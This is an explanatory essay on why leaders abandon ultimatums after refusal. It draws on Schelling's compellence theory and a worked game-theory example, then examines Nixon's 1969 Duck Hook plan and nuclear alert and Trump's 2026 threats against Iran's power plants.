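# Why leaders drop their ultimatums when the other side refuses, and what changes for agents bound to their threats

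## Threats, ultimatums and the decision after a refusal

Compellence is the use of a threat to make someone do something or stop doing it, while deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from starting. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no ready counterpart to "deterrence". Compellent threats often fail: the target refuses, and the leader who announced a punishment has to decide whether to inflict it. Some leaders do, but others back down even after threatening something terrible, as Richard Nixon did in his 1969 ultimatum to North Vietnam. Historians and political scientists offer competing explanations of these retreats, which matter for deciding whether a threatener should keep the freedom to retreat.

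Deterrent and compellent threats differ in who has to act first. In Schelling's illustration, a car blocks a road. Its driver deters the other driver simply by staying put, since they will collide only if the other driver chooses to. The other driver, who wants the road clear, has to threaten to ram the stationary car, which means getting up speed. A refusal therefore leaves a compeller in an awkward position. The target has usually just gone on as before, so the threatener has to start any violence that follows, whereas a threatener enforcing a deterrent threat is reacting to something the target did.

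Compellence also needs a timetable. "There has to be a deadline, otherwise tomorrow never comes," Schelling wrote. The deadline must leave enough time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. An ultimatum is a compellent threat that states all its parts, which George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, list as a specific demand, a time limit and a threat of punishment for noncompliance. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 episodes in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened force. Few of these threats carried an explicit deadline, because leaders like to stay flexible in a crisis. A deadline takes away some of that flexibility by fixing the day by which the threatener has to act, which also makes it easier for historians to tell whether it did.

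Whether a threat works depends on two of the target's beliefs. Credibility is how likely the target thinks punishment is if it refuses, and assurance is how confident it is that complying will spare it. In Schelling's example, a gunman says "One more step and I shoot." This gives the listener a reason to stop only if he believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Assurance is harder to supply in compellence than in deterrence, because a target that withdraws one mile has little proof that it won't be told to withdraw another.

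Once the target has refused or let the deadline pass, the threatener must decide whether to carry out the punishment. This situation is known as a called bluff, but the phrase is slightly misleading because the threatener may not have been bluffing. George and Simons use it for cases where a weaker state cares a great deal about the stakes and stands firm, so that the stronger state has to back off or escalate, whether or not it was bluffing. A bluff is a threat the threatener never intended to carry out, while an abandoned threat is made with real intent or real preparation and later dropped. Schelling remarked that nations have done both. An outside observer sees the same outcome in either case, because the threat is not carried out.

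Pure bluffs seem to be uncommon. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) cites an older study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found them extremely rare and vaguely worded. Threats can be insincere in other ways, though. Sechser mentions leaders who plan to attack whatever the answer, and leaders who make a demand so harsh that they expect and want a refusal, as Austria's leaders apparently did with Serbia in July 1914. These leaders were willing to punish but did not mean their offer to refrain if the other side complied.

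### Five things that can follow a refusal

Full execution means carrying out the announced punishment on the announced scale. Partial execution means carrying out the same kind of punishment on a smaller scale, such as a few air strikes after a threat of sustained bombing. A substitute action is a lesser or different act in place of the punishment. Postponement delays the punishment, usually to a new date. Silence means the deadline passes and the threatener neither acts nor explains.

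In the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the United States carried out its threat almost in full. Iraq rejected the American demand that it leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies drove the Iraqi army out. Berlin is the standard example of postponement. In November 1958, as War on the Rocks recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to sign a German peace treaty that would lead to their withdrawal from West Berlin. Otherwise, Moscow would make its own treaty with East Germany, which could then expel them. The Western powers reacted negatively, and Khrushchev extended the deadline by another six months.

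Substitute action, postponement and silence are easy to confuse. Just after the deadline they look much alike, because in each case the threatener has not carried out the announced punishment and has good reason to be vague about what comes next. A postponement turns into silence when the new date also passes, and a silent threatener may be preparing to strike late. A substitute is recognisable only if somebody can connect it with the threat. A naval exercise the following month, for example, might replace the punishment, be a first step towards it, or be a coincidence.

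Leaders make use of the confusion. Snyder and Borghard's list of excuses for escaping a commitment includes claiming that minor measures, such as a boycott of the opponent's Olympics, have already fulfilled the threat, and that the response will come later or indirectly, perhaps through a larger defence budget. A leader who points to the boycott is passing off a substitute as execution, while one who promises a later response may be passing off silence as postponement. Silence can also be mistaken for success if the target eventually does what the threatener wanted for reasons of its own. Iran refused to release its American hostages in 1979 and let them go in 1981, but Sechser notes that the American threat of force had dissipated by then, so the release does not count as compliance.

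When a leader carries out only part of a threat, the intent can be unclear. George and Simons describe "exemplary" force, a small military action meant to show that more will follow. A few strikes after a refused ultimatum might be exemplary force, or they might be all the threatener was ever going to do. Snyder and Borghard argue that a show of force that fails to produce compliance adds to a leader's exposure, although they acknowledge that a leader who did something could instead be seen as having partly kept the promise. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the leader ordered at the time and what the target heard.

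### A small game with numbers

People may refuse even when threatened with a terrible punishment if they know that carrying out the threat would defeat its purpose. Schelling recalls a scene from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica* in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive keeps his mouth shut, and the mate laughs because all three know that a man with a cut throat cannot tell them anything. The captain puts the knife away.

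A simple game makes the point more general. The threatener has already made the threat, and the target chooses whether to comply. If the target complies, the threatener gains 10 and the target loses 8. If the target refuses, the threatener chooses whether to punish. If it does, it loses 4 and the target loses 20. Both sides know all the numbers.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
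| Target complies | +10 | −8 |
| Target refuses, threatener punishes | −4 | −20 |
| Target refuses, threatener does not punish | 0 | 0 |

We can solve such a game by backward induction, which Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, teaches as a way of finding out which threats are credible. We start with the last decision and work towards the first. If the target has refused, the threatener gets −4 by punishing and 0 by not punishing. It can't get the 10 either way, so it does better not to punish. The target can work this out in advance, so it compares −8 for complying with 0 for refusing, and refuses.

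This argument doesn't depend on the size of the punishment. If the target lost 2,000 instead of 20, it would still refuse, as long as carrying out the punishment left the threatener at all worse off. The historical record loosely fits this. Sechser found that nuclear-armed states threatening non-nuclear ones obtained full compliance in 6 of 33 episodes, compared with 81 of 177 in all other pairings. This is a raw correlation, and nuclear states may have chosen harder disputes, but it doesn't support the idea that targets are more likely to comply when the threatener has a more frightening arsenal.

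Now suppose backing down lowers the threatener's payoff by *b*. One possible source of this loss is what political scientists call an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers for making a threat and not carrying it out. After a refusal, the threatener gets −*b* if it backs down and −4 if it punishes, so it will punish whenever *b* is greater than 4. If *b* is 5, the target faces a choice between −8 for complying and −20 for refusing, and it complies. The threatener gets its 10 without having to punish or back down. If *b* is 3, the threatener would rather back down, so the target still refuses, and the threatener ends up worse off than if it had made no threat.

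Schelling reached the same conclusion without the numbers. He thought an adversary will expect a government to reconsider at the last minute and find a way to grant what his children called "one more chance". To defeat that expectation, the government has to make failing to react either enormously damaging to itself or impossible. It can make it impossible by binding itself, which means giving up in advance the ability to withhold the punishment. In the game, this removes the bottom row of the table and the target complies, but if the target refuses anyway, the threatener ends up with −4.

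In the original game, with no penalty for backing down, one possible pair of plans is for the target to comply and the threatener to punish any refusal. Neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone, because the target prefers −8 to −20 and the threatener never has to carry out the punishment. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium, even though this one depends on a punishment that the threatener would not inflict if the target refused. Schelling had the intuition of an "incredible threat", but Kamiński (2017) observes that it proved difficult to formalise. The German economist Reinhard Selten formalised it in 1965 with subgame perfection, which became one of the theory's main ideas. A subgame is what remains of a game from some decision point onward. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each side's plan is the best it can do in every subgame, including the ones that play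 never reaches. The textbook chapter *Subgame Perfection* says that this condition rules out equilibria that rest on promises nobody would honour. In the original game, the only pair of plans that meets the condition is for the target to refuse and the threatener not to punish.

Real threateners also have a future to consider. Selten's own example, which Econlib retells, is a chain store that threatens a price war if a rival opens near any of its branches. A losing fight in one town may be worthwhile if it keeps the rival out of the others. In the game above, such a future benefit works just like *b*, so the threatener punishes once it exceeds 4. But if the number of towns is finite and known, backward induction undermines this threat too. In the last town, the store has no later challenge to deter, so it will not fight. Everyone can foresee that, so a fight in the second-last town deters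 nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. This is hard to believe as a prediction about a real store. Kamiński reports that puzzles of this kind, together with experimental evidence, greatly reduced the appeal of backward induction in some games. A single ultimatum needs only two steps of reasoning, so this doubt about backward induction has less force there.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that both sides know everything. If they did, no threatener who stood to lose by backing down would have their bluff called, because one with *b* between 0 and 4 would foresee the refusal and say nothing, and one with *b* above 4 would get compliance. Threateners who would lose by backing down do meet refusals because the parties have to guess. If the target thinks punishment has probability *p*, it expects to lose 20*p* by refusing and 8 by complying, so the threat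 is credible enough to make it comply when *p* is above 0.4. The target also needs assurance that complying will spare it. If it suspects, with probability *q*, that it will be punished even after complying, it expects to lose 8 + 20*q* by complying, and *p* has to exceed *q* by more than 0.4. Even a threat that is certain to be carried out fails if the target puts *q* above 0.6.

Guesswork also gives a threatener that would back down a reason to make the threat anyway. With *b* at 3, threatening is worthwhile on average if the chance of compliance is better than 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent. A threatener that makes the threat knowing it would back down is bluffing. One with *b* at 6 that expects to lose 4 by punishing is sincere. But if that expected loss rises to 9 before the deadline, because allies object or the military plan looks worse, backing down becomes the better choice and it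 drops the threat. Much of the argument over dropped ultimatums is about which of these numbers changed, and whether the leader was weighing losses of this kind at all.

### Two problems of evidence

The refusals historians can study are not a representative sample of threats. Targets complied in full in 87 of Sechser's 210 episodes (41.4 per cent), and when a target complies, it does not test whether the threat was a bluff.

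The distortion can be large. Suppose the game above has 100 threateners, of whom 60 would punish a refusal (their *b* is 6) and 40 would not (their *b* is 2). Targets judge correctly which kind they face three times in four, and they comply only when they expect punishment. Of the 60 who would punish, 45 get compliance and 15 meet a refusal and carry out the threat. Of the 40 who would not, 10 get compliance and 30 meet a refusal and back down. A historian who looked only at the 45 refusals would find that threateners carried out one threat in three, even though 60 of the 100 were ready to do so.

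The record also leaves out threats that leaders chose not to make. Snyder and Borghard discuss an argument by the political scientist Kenneth Schultz that the more a leader would suffer for backing down, the less often anyone will see it happen, since leaders avoid threats that might put them in that position. They think the argument goes too far, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, and researchers can examine the consequences.

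Leaders also don't usually back down when an ultimatum is refused. Tim Sweijs of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) compiled 87 ultimatums from 1920 to 2020, and HCSS's *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy* reports that almost half ended in compliance. In a 2017 newspaper interview that HCSS reproduced, Sweijs said of an earlier set of 86 that half the targets refused, that the issuers then turned to coercive measures or force, and that in nine cases out of ten they eventually got their way. If that last figure covers the whole set, the issuer still got what it wanted after roughly four refusals in five. This is not exactly the rate at which issuers carried out their threats, because an issuer can prevail by means other than the punishment it announced. But it agrees with Snyder and Borghard's observation that leaders who issue unambiguous ultimatums have almost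 always been resolved to fight. Abandoned ultimatums are exceptions in a group of leaders who were mostly ready to act, so they are a poor guide to how often threats are empty. Sechser's count omits Nixon's case because it excludes threats between states already at war with each other.

The other problem is that testimony can be unreliable. A leader who backed down can always say that circumstances changed, and sometimes this is true. Snyder and Borghard give the example of the Reagan administration, which backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. But a leader caught bluffing would say much the same thing. In later accounts, someone who wants to look tough may insist that the threat was real, someone who wants to look shrewd may call it a bluff, and an adviser who argued against the punishment is likely to remember the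 argument as decisive.

Documents written before the deadline are better evidence of intent than memoirs, but the preparations they record do not prove that a leader meant to act. In Sechser's data, threats with a visible show of force won full compliance half the time (81 of 162), compared with only 6 of 48 threats without one, so a bluffer has good reason to move ships and troops. Preparations the target could not see are stronger evidence because they cannot make a bluff more convincing, although a leader may order secret plans merely to keep an option open. Hindsight also makes it easy to conclude that a threat that was not carried out was never going to be. Sechser kept even doubtful threats in the data because insincerity that looks obvious afterwards was not necessarily clear to anyone at the time.

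## Nixon's 1969 ultimatum to Hanoi and the cancelled Duck Hook plan

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 hoping to end the Vietnam War quickly and on good terms. That summer he threatened North Vietnam with severe force unless it compromised by 1 November. His staff secretly planned the attack, but he cancelled it in October. American archives have since released many of the planning papers, which were not meant for Hanoi to read.

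### The Korean precedent

Nixon had been Dwight Eisenhower's vice president when the Korean War ended in 1953, and many Republicans believed a nuclear threat had ended it. The National Security Archive (2023), a research institute in Washington, traces how the story grew. In May 1953 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that if the armistice talks failed, the United States would probably fight harder and might widen the war. Dulles assumed Nehru would tell the Chinese. An armistice followed in July. Two years later an American admiral, C. Turner Joy, credited nuclear threats with the Communist side's concessions, and in 1956 Dulles claimed in *Life* magazine to have delivered an unmistakable nuclear warning.

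The written record gives the story only weak support. In 1965 Eisenhower told President Lyndon Johnson that he had warned China, through Nehru, that he would use nuclear weapons. An official who searched the files for Johnson's Secretary of State found nothing so specific, only messages to Nehru and to the Soviet foreign minister that could conceivably be read that way. In his notes of the conversation with Nehru, Dulles wrote of "stronger, rather than lesser" military exertion and a wider conflict. The Archive's historians think that even if these hints reached Mao Zedong as intended, other considerations mattered far more to his decision.

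Nixon nonetheless concluded from Korea that threats could change an adversary's conduct. Korea was an odd case to learn from. Even if Eisenhower's threats led the Chinese to sign the armistice, as Republicans claimed, he never had to decide what to do after a refusal.

### From a feint to an ultimatum

A week after his inauguration, Nixon had lunch at the Pentagon with Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Someone, probably Nixon or Kissinger, suggested military moves that might "jar" the North Vietnamese into being more forthcoming at the Paris peace talks. The chiefs' staff drew up a list of real or pretended actions, ranging from raids and a blockade of Haiphong, the main port, to a "technical escalation", which meant hinting at nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, partly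 by sending experts on such weapons to the Far East. Laird passed the list on in February and wrote that its disadvantages impressed him more than its chances of producing progress in Paris.

In April Nixon approved a pretence of this kind, in which Navy pilots would practise dropping mines in the Philippines and the Gulf of Tonkin so that Hanoi would think the Americans were about to close its ports. The planners wanted to put North Vietnam's leaders in a "state of indecision". This was a bluff in the strict sense, since Nixon and Kissinger turned to a real mining operation only after the feint had failed to intimidate Hanoi. It did alarm two Senate investigators, who learned in early August that the Navy had shipped 1,000 mines to Subic Bay. They did not believe the officers who told them the training was routine, and they took their worries to Senator J. William Fulbright, who raised the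 danger of escalation with Laird.

On 15 July, Nixon met Jean Sainteny, a former French official who knew the leaders in Hanoi, and gave him the ultimatum to deliver orally. The White House (1969) kept a translation of Sainteny's notes, although he had asked for it to be destroyed once Nixon had seen it. Nixon hoped for a positive outcome from the Paris talks by 1 November, the first anniversary of the American halt to the bombing of North Vietnam. If there was no "valid solution" by then, he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force". Releasing a few prisoners would not be enough, because he wanted steps showing that the war was about to end. He was determined to end it soon whatever the public thought, and he would not let Hanoi draw out the talks until Americans grew tired.

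Hanoi refused Sainteny a visa, so Kissinger repeated the threat in person. On 4 August he met Xuan Thuy, who led the North Vietnamese delegation, at Sainteny's home in Paris. According to the American record, *Memorandum of Conversation* (1969), Kissinger read from notes that Nixon had personally approved. He said that without major progress by 1 November, the United States would have to take "measures of the greatest consequences".

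Xuan Thuy asked whether the two sides had to settle everything by 1 November, when American troops would still be in Vietnam. Kissinger answered that they needed an understanding that made clear when all the troops would be out. The deadline was exact, but the demand was loose and the punishment unspecified. A vague threat can frighten people more than a specific one, but the vagueness also let Nixon decide later whether Hanoi had done enough, and whether some other action of his counted as the punishment.

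Kissinger also softened the message. He said that, as a sign of goodwill, the United States would make another withdrawal before the deadline, somewhat larger than the 25,000 men it had already taken out, and would cut its air operations by 10 per cent. A government that hoped to outlast the Americans could take this as encouragement. Xuan Thuy replied that if the war continued or expanded, his side would have to go on fighting. Kissinger took heart that the reply was not more forceful, and told Nixon the next day that the chance of success had risen from one in ten to one in three or four. Nixon suspected that Hanoi would "try to diddle us along". On 25 August Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's president, answered a letter from Nixon without accepting the American terms. He died early in September.

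Nixon and Kissinger also put pressure on Moscow, hoping it would press Hanoi. The State Department volume that contains the *Memorandum of Conversation* describes how Nixon telephoned, by arrangement, while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 27 September. Kissinger then told Dobrynin that, as the president had just put it, the train had left the station and was heading down the track. Dobrynin said he hoped it was an aeroplane, which would leave some room for manoeuvre. Kissinger replied that the president chose his words carefully and meant a train. They wanted Dobrynin to think that Nixon could no longer turn back, but he still could, and he probably did so within ten days.

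### What Duck Hook contained

In July, naval officers wrote a plan, code-named "Duck Hook", to mine the approaches to Haiphong using one, two or three aircraft carriers. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of a White House meeting on 11 October, drafted by the Navy's chief, Admiral Thomas Moorer, explains the reasoning. Haiphong took in about 165,000 tons a month, roughly 90 per cent of North Vietnam's requirements. If mines closed it, the railways would have to carry seven to ten times their usual traffic. Trains would have to run day and night, so each break in the line would do more harm and take longer to repair. CIA analysts, however, thought that Hanoi could keep its economy going with reserves and overland imports, and that a blockade would disrupt it only temporarily.

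Kissinger and his aides decided that mining alone would not be enough. Kissinger set up a small planning committee, the "September Group", and told it to examine a "savage, decisive blow", because he refused to believe that a "little fourth-rate power" had no breaking point. Burr and Kimball (2006), in *Nixon White House Considered Nuclear Options Against North Vietnam, Declassified Documents Reveal*, identify several of those involved, including Kissinger's aides Anthony Lake and Roger Morris, and Captain Rembrandt Robinson, a naval officer who worked for both the White House and the Joint Chiefs. Through Robinson, Kissinger could get military advice without asking Laird, whom he regarded as an adversary on Vietnam.

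The concept of operations of 13 September, *Vietnam Contingency Planning* (1969), proposed attacks in bursts of 48 to 72 hours over about six months. The first would come by 1 November, to make use of the weather between two monsoons. Officials would study Hanoi's reaction to each burst before starting the next. The planners sorted the possible actions by five "decision points" in Washington. At the first, American forces would mine the ports and attack the North's air force. Later actions included bombing the port of Haiphong, sending ground troops on raids into Laos and Cambodia, and breaching the Red River dikes, at first partly and then completely. The nuclear options came at the fourth and fifth decision points, and an amphibious landing at the fifth.

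By 2 October the planners were considering a more limited operation. The *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* of that date described phases of about four strike days, which bad weather might stretch to a week. In a sample first phase, aircraft would mine six deep-water ports, attack about 120 North Vietnamese jets, and destroy six power stations and five storage sites. The Americans would then pause and wait for a diplomatic answer. If none came, a second phase would hit the Hanoi–Haiphong area and breach the levees in the densely settled Red River Delta. The strikes were meant to convince Hanoi that the alternative to compromise was "unacceptable damage to their society" without destroying the country or its government, which might bring in China or the Soviet Union. Duck Hook would therefore have both punished Hanoi for ignoring the ultimatum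 and begun another round of compellence, which Hanoi could also refuse.

Kissinger expected "extremely tough resistance" and did not promise that the plan would work. If Hanoi stayed intransigent, he saw no better than an even chance that the Soviets would press it hard, and he warned that the United States had to be ready to "spill Soviet blood". He expected to lose up to 5 per cent of the aircraft and to cause considerable civilian casualties. The United States could lay the mines on most days in November, but the weather would suit attacks on the key bridges only about one day in four.

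### What the papers show about nuclear weapons

The September paper included two nuclear options. One was the "clean nuclear interdiction" of three passes between North Vietnam and Laos, on the supply route to the South. "Clean" probably meant a small weapon that produced little fallout. The other was a nuclear attack on two railways linking North Vietnam with China. The National Security Archive thinks this may be the only time Nixon's planners put nuclear options on paper.

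Kissinger's aides took the subject seriously enough to raise problems with it. On 17 September Lake asked what else the United States would do after setting such a precedent, and what it would do if the attacks failed. On 29 September he and Morris told Robinson that Nixon would have to decide beforehand how far he was willing to go, because he could not face the question of tactical nuclear weapons halfway through. An attachment to the papers of 2 October includes the question, "Should we be prepared to use nuclear weapons?" The plan of operations in the same bundle does not mention nuclear weapons.

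So people close to Kissinger thought nuclear use was an open question that September. But none of these papers shows Nixon or Kissinger asking for a nuclear plan, and the Archive reports that records of the group's discussions remain closed. Morris remembered seeing plans for nuclear air bursts over at least two sites, while Lake had no memory of nuclear planning, though he accepted that he must have heard something to write as he did. Laird called the idea "laughable" but added that for Kissinger "nothing was out of consideration". In a second-hand account by the journalist Seymour Hersh, Kissinger told his staff that the administration's policy was not to use nuclear weapons, but he did not exclude using a single device to block a railway pass to China.

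In 2006 Burr and Kimball had only the two later papers, and judged the references in them too thin to establish whether Nixon or Kissinger had requested nuclear plans. Kimball and Burr (2018) are more definite, and describe the September paper as including an option to drop two atomic bombs. The September paper lists two options but gives no number of weapons, and three passes and two railways would presumably need more than two. Kimball and Burr also report that South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, said someone was advising Nixon to use a nuclear weapon against the North, though Thieu's source is unclear.

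The warnings to Hanoi never mentioned nuclear weapons, but Sainteny's message did say that Nixon would "resort to any means necessary", which left room for them. Winston Lord, another Kissinger aide, said he could not comprehend anyone thinking of using them, but he allowed that the White House would not have gone out of its way to calm Vietnamese fears. These papers don't rule out that Nixon may have valued the possibility of nuclear use mainly because Hanoi might fear it.

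### When Nixon dropped the attack

Burr and Kimball put the cancellation between 2 and 6 October, and events before and after those dates are consistent with this. On 27 September, in another conversation shortly after the staged call, Nixon asked Kissinger whether the attack, which he called "the tough move", could be moved up to before 15 October, according to notes in the same State Department volume. Opponents of the war planned a large protest for that day, and he did not want to seem to be reacting to it. (The Archive dates this conversation to 29 September, but Nixon ended it by saying he would see Kissinger on Monday, and the 29th was a Monday.) By 9 October Kissinger's aide Alexander Haig was telephoning the Pentagon to arrange the military alert that Burr and Kimball regard as compensation for the cancelled attack.

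Kissinger objected to striking early because Hanoi might still want to make a move. He put the chance at 10 per cent, and said that if the Americans hit first "it will look as if we tricked them". Hanoi still had time to comply, so an early strike would have undermined the assurance that complying would prevent an attack.

Nixon and Kissinger kept talking as if the attack might happen, which makes the early date harder to accept. On 10 October Kissinger said that the Joint Chiefs should believe Nixon was serious about "the November 1 plan", or they would not cooperate in planning it. Nixon said the plan had to be ready. The next day Wheeler briefed Nixon on Pruning Knife, the chiefs' own version of the operation. According to the State Department record, Wheeler called it militarily unsound because it was too short. Nixon then asked what the forces could do in two weeks and requested new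 plans for attacks of 7 and 14 days, in both the wet and dry seasons, which suggests he had not simply given up.

At the same meeting, though, Nixon said the United States could keep up its present efforts for a year and would have to act if it had made no progress by the following September. He also said he would hit the North Vietnamese hard if they launched an offensive. Soon afterwards, in another *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1969), Kissinger asked Laird for an additional plan for a three-day campaign that would include no mining and be launched only in response to enemy provocation. The planning had moved from compellence towards deterrence, since Hanoi could avoid this attack by not escalating, whereas in July Nixon had demanded that it help end the war.

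The other dates are later. In his memoirs, Kissinger recounts advising Nixon on 17 October to defer Duck Hook until he could assess how many troops Hanoi was sending south for the rest of the year. Some accounts use 1 November, when the deadline passed without an attack. On 3 November, Nixon asked on television for support for a gradual withdrawal. The White House published the July letter to Ho and Ho's reply that day, according to the editors' notes to a Kissinger memorandum about the letter.

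These dates probably mark stages of a single retreat. Nixon seems to have given up the 1 November attack in the first week of October while keeping the planning alive in case of a new offensive, and by 17 October Kissinger was advising him to set the planning aside too for the time being. None of these papers is an order cancelling Duck Hook, so the first stage is an inference from what Nixon did next. Hanoi's leaders could see none of this and had to judge the threat by whether bombs fell after 1 November.

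### The reasons in the documents

The papers and the historians who have worked through them supply at least seven reasons for dropping the attack:

- Hanoi had not moved. Nixon had concluded by early October that three months of threats had made no impression.
- Moscow had not helped, which lowered the odds that an attack would work.
- Laird and the Secretary of State, William Rogers, opposed escalation.
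- Nixon doubted that public support would last for the three to six months the operation might take. Laird had predicted relatively high support for three.
- Protests planned for 15 October and 13–15 November fell on either side of the launch date. They might grow in response to the attack and blunt its effect on Hanoi.
- Fighting in South Vietnam had slackened. If this meant that Vietnamization was working (the policy of handing the war over to South Vietnamese forces), Nixon had an alternative.
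- The military case was in dispute. Laird warned that the chiefs' plan could cost more than 100 aircraft in five days, kill many civilians and risk a confrontation with the Soviet Union without producing a decisive result.

Some of these explanations fit the dates better than others. Laird sent his critique of the chiefs' plan on 8 October. The National Security Archive says the critique's arguments very likely influenced Nixon, but if he had decided by the 6th, they came too late to affect that decision. Either he decided later, or Laird's earlier objections, which went back to February, influenced him. Kissinger told Nixon that the critique was inadequate and that neither Laird nor the chiefs had addressed the operation the White House had in mind.

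On 11 October Nixon told the chiefs that the enemy was deliberately holding back for political reasons, and Moorer added that Hanoi could step up the fighting whenever it liked. If Nixon believed that, the lull in the fighting was poor evidence that Vietnamization was succeeding, although he said at the same meeting that he was convinced the policy would work if he had enough time.

### The secret alert

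Nixon later wrote that he had not wanted the Communists to mistake for weakness "the lack of dramatic action on my part in carrying out the ultimatum". In place of the attack, he used an alert that had been meant to accompany it. Between 13 and 30 October, American forces around the world carried out what the Pentagon called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test, which amounted to a nuclear alert. The idea came from the Duck Hook planning. A version from the summer had included a heightened alert alongside the mining, and the list of questions attached to the 2 October memorandum raised it again.

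The Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, stopped its training flights so that more aircraft would be ready for war. It resumed flying on 18 October, stopped again on the 25th, and flew nuclear-armed B-52s on a northern patrol from the 27th to the 30th. In mid-October, Wheeler (1969) proposed further measures in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, which Laird forwarded to Kissinger with his agreement. The measures included warship movements and the shadowing of Soviet merchant ships bound for Haiphong. The State Department covers the alert in a chapter of an official volume, but it published Wheeler's list without mentioning that the B-52s would be armed. The Archive obtained that detail separately.

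Kissinger wanted the Soviets to see that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969". Wheeler was more cautious, telling his commanders that the measures were to be "discernible to the Soviets but should not be threatening" and that the formal level of alert would stay the same. But the Pentagon had already planned a worldwide rehearsal of nuclear war procedures for the same period, and an intelligence official warned that Soviet listeners might pick up a practice message about using nuclear weapons while watching real American forces prepare. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, and Laird instead cut the rehearsal back to the Washington area.

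Nixon meanwhile tried the madman strategy, which means making an extreme threat believable by seeming irrational enough to carry it out. The State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant* shows him coaching Kissinger, on the eve of a meeting with Dobrynin on 21 October, to shake his head and say of the president, "I am sorry, Mr. Ambassador, but he is out of control." If Dobrynin asked whether this was a threat, Kissinger was to say that the president just wanted "a little movement".

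There is little sign that Moscow or Hanoi took notice of the alert. In a briefing for 20 October, Laird's staff were still asking whether Soviet or North Vietnamese sources were picking up the tests, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the alert. American intelligence agencies watched for reactions, but the government has declassified only one of the Soviet moves they reported, a change of course by some ships in the Red Sea. The Archive has found no mention of the alert in Soviet memoirs. The alert did not change Moscow's policy on Vietnam or Hanoi's position in Paris, and nobody had told either government that it was a substitute for the attack. China did put its forces on alert, in response either to the American measures or to a Soviet reaction to them.

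Because the alert had no stated purpose, another possible explanation is that Nixon was trying to deter a Soviet attack on China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and Washington took the danger of a larger war seriously. On 29 September a White House committee under Kissinger was revising a contingency paper on Sino-Soviet hostilities. Wheeler's orders to his commanders mentioned a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union, and the Strategic Air Command received no explanation of the alert's purpose. We would expect all of this if Nixon ordered the alert because of China.

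The evidence that the alert was about Vietnam is more direct. Kissinger tied it to 1 November, which was Nixon's deadline for Hanoi and had no known significance for China. He and Haig insisted on shadowing ships bound for Haiphong after Wheeler had dropped the idea to save money. The reports on Soviet reactions are in Nixon's Vietnam files, and Nixon linked the alert to the ultimatum, though only in retrospect. He could have had both purposes, since a show of readiness aimed at Moscow might serve either. But if the alert was meant to protect China, it is strange that it was kept secret from the Chinese, who seem to have been frightened by it or its effects.

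### Bluff or abandoned threat

The ultimatum fits the definition of an abandoned threat better than a bluff. A bluff would hardly have required months of secret work on targets, weather and Soviet reactions, or a draft of the speech announcing the attack. The strongest evidence is Nixon's telephone conversation with Kissinger on 27 September. Nixon asked to attack more than two weeks before the deadline, and he had no reason to pretend to Kissinger.

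Still, Nixon's intent was never as firm as his warnings implied. When he made the threat in July, the only plan was for mining, and he worked out afterwards what the threat would involve. Three weeks before the deadline, the White House and the Joint Chiefs still disagreed about the operation's purpose. The State Department's editors say that Nixon never saw Kissinger's memorandum of 2 October, though Burr and Kimball think Kissinger probably briefed him on the planning. Nixon may have meant to attack only if the plan looked good enough when the time came, which is hard to distinguish from wanting to keep the option open.

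Whether Nixon was bluffing also depends on the date. In August and September he was preparing to carry out the attack he threatened. If he had given up the 1 November attack by the first week of October, he was bluffing about that deadline two weeks later, when he told Kissinger to describe him to Dobrynin as out of control.

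## The American threats against Iran's power plants in 2026

Nixon delivered his ultimatum in secret, so few people could notice when he let it lapse. President Donald Trump posted many of his 2026 threats against Iran on social media, where anyone could compare them with what American forces did next. The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by almost completely closing the Strait of Hormuz, which in peacetime carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. Trump first threatened Iran's power plants to make Iran reopen the strait.

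### Threats and withdrawals from March to December

On 21 March Trump wrote that the United States would "hit and obliterate" Iran's power plants, starting with the biggest, unless the strait fully opened. Business Recorder's *Iran minister says US, Israeli strikes caused ‘heavy damage’* (2026) reports that he gave Iran 48 hours, which made the threat a true ultimatum. ABC News' *7 times Trump said he'd launch devastating strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that two days later he postponed the strikes for five days, citing constructive talks. On 26 March he added ten days, which he said the Iranian government had requested. By 29 March, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Iran had rejected a 15-point American proposal and wanted war reparations.

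The new deadline, the evening of 6 April, slipped by a day. Pakistan, which was mediating, had proposed a 45-day ceasefire on 5 April, but Iran had rejected it and offered its own ten-point plan. On the morning of 7 April Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again", unless "less radical minds" prevailed in Iran. About ten hours later he called off the strikes and announced a two-week ceasefire. Less than two hours remained before the deadline, according to Associated Press' *Iran déjà vu* (2026). When the two weeks ended without a settlement, Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely. He said Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, and Field Marshal Asim Munir had asked him to hold off until Iran's divided leaders could agree on a proposal.

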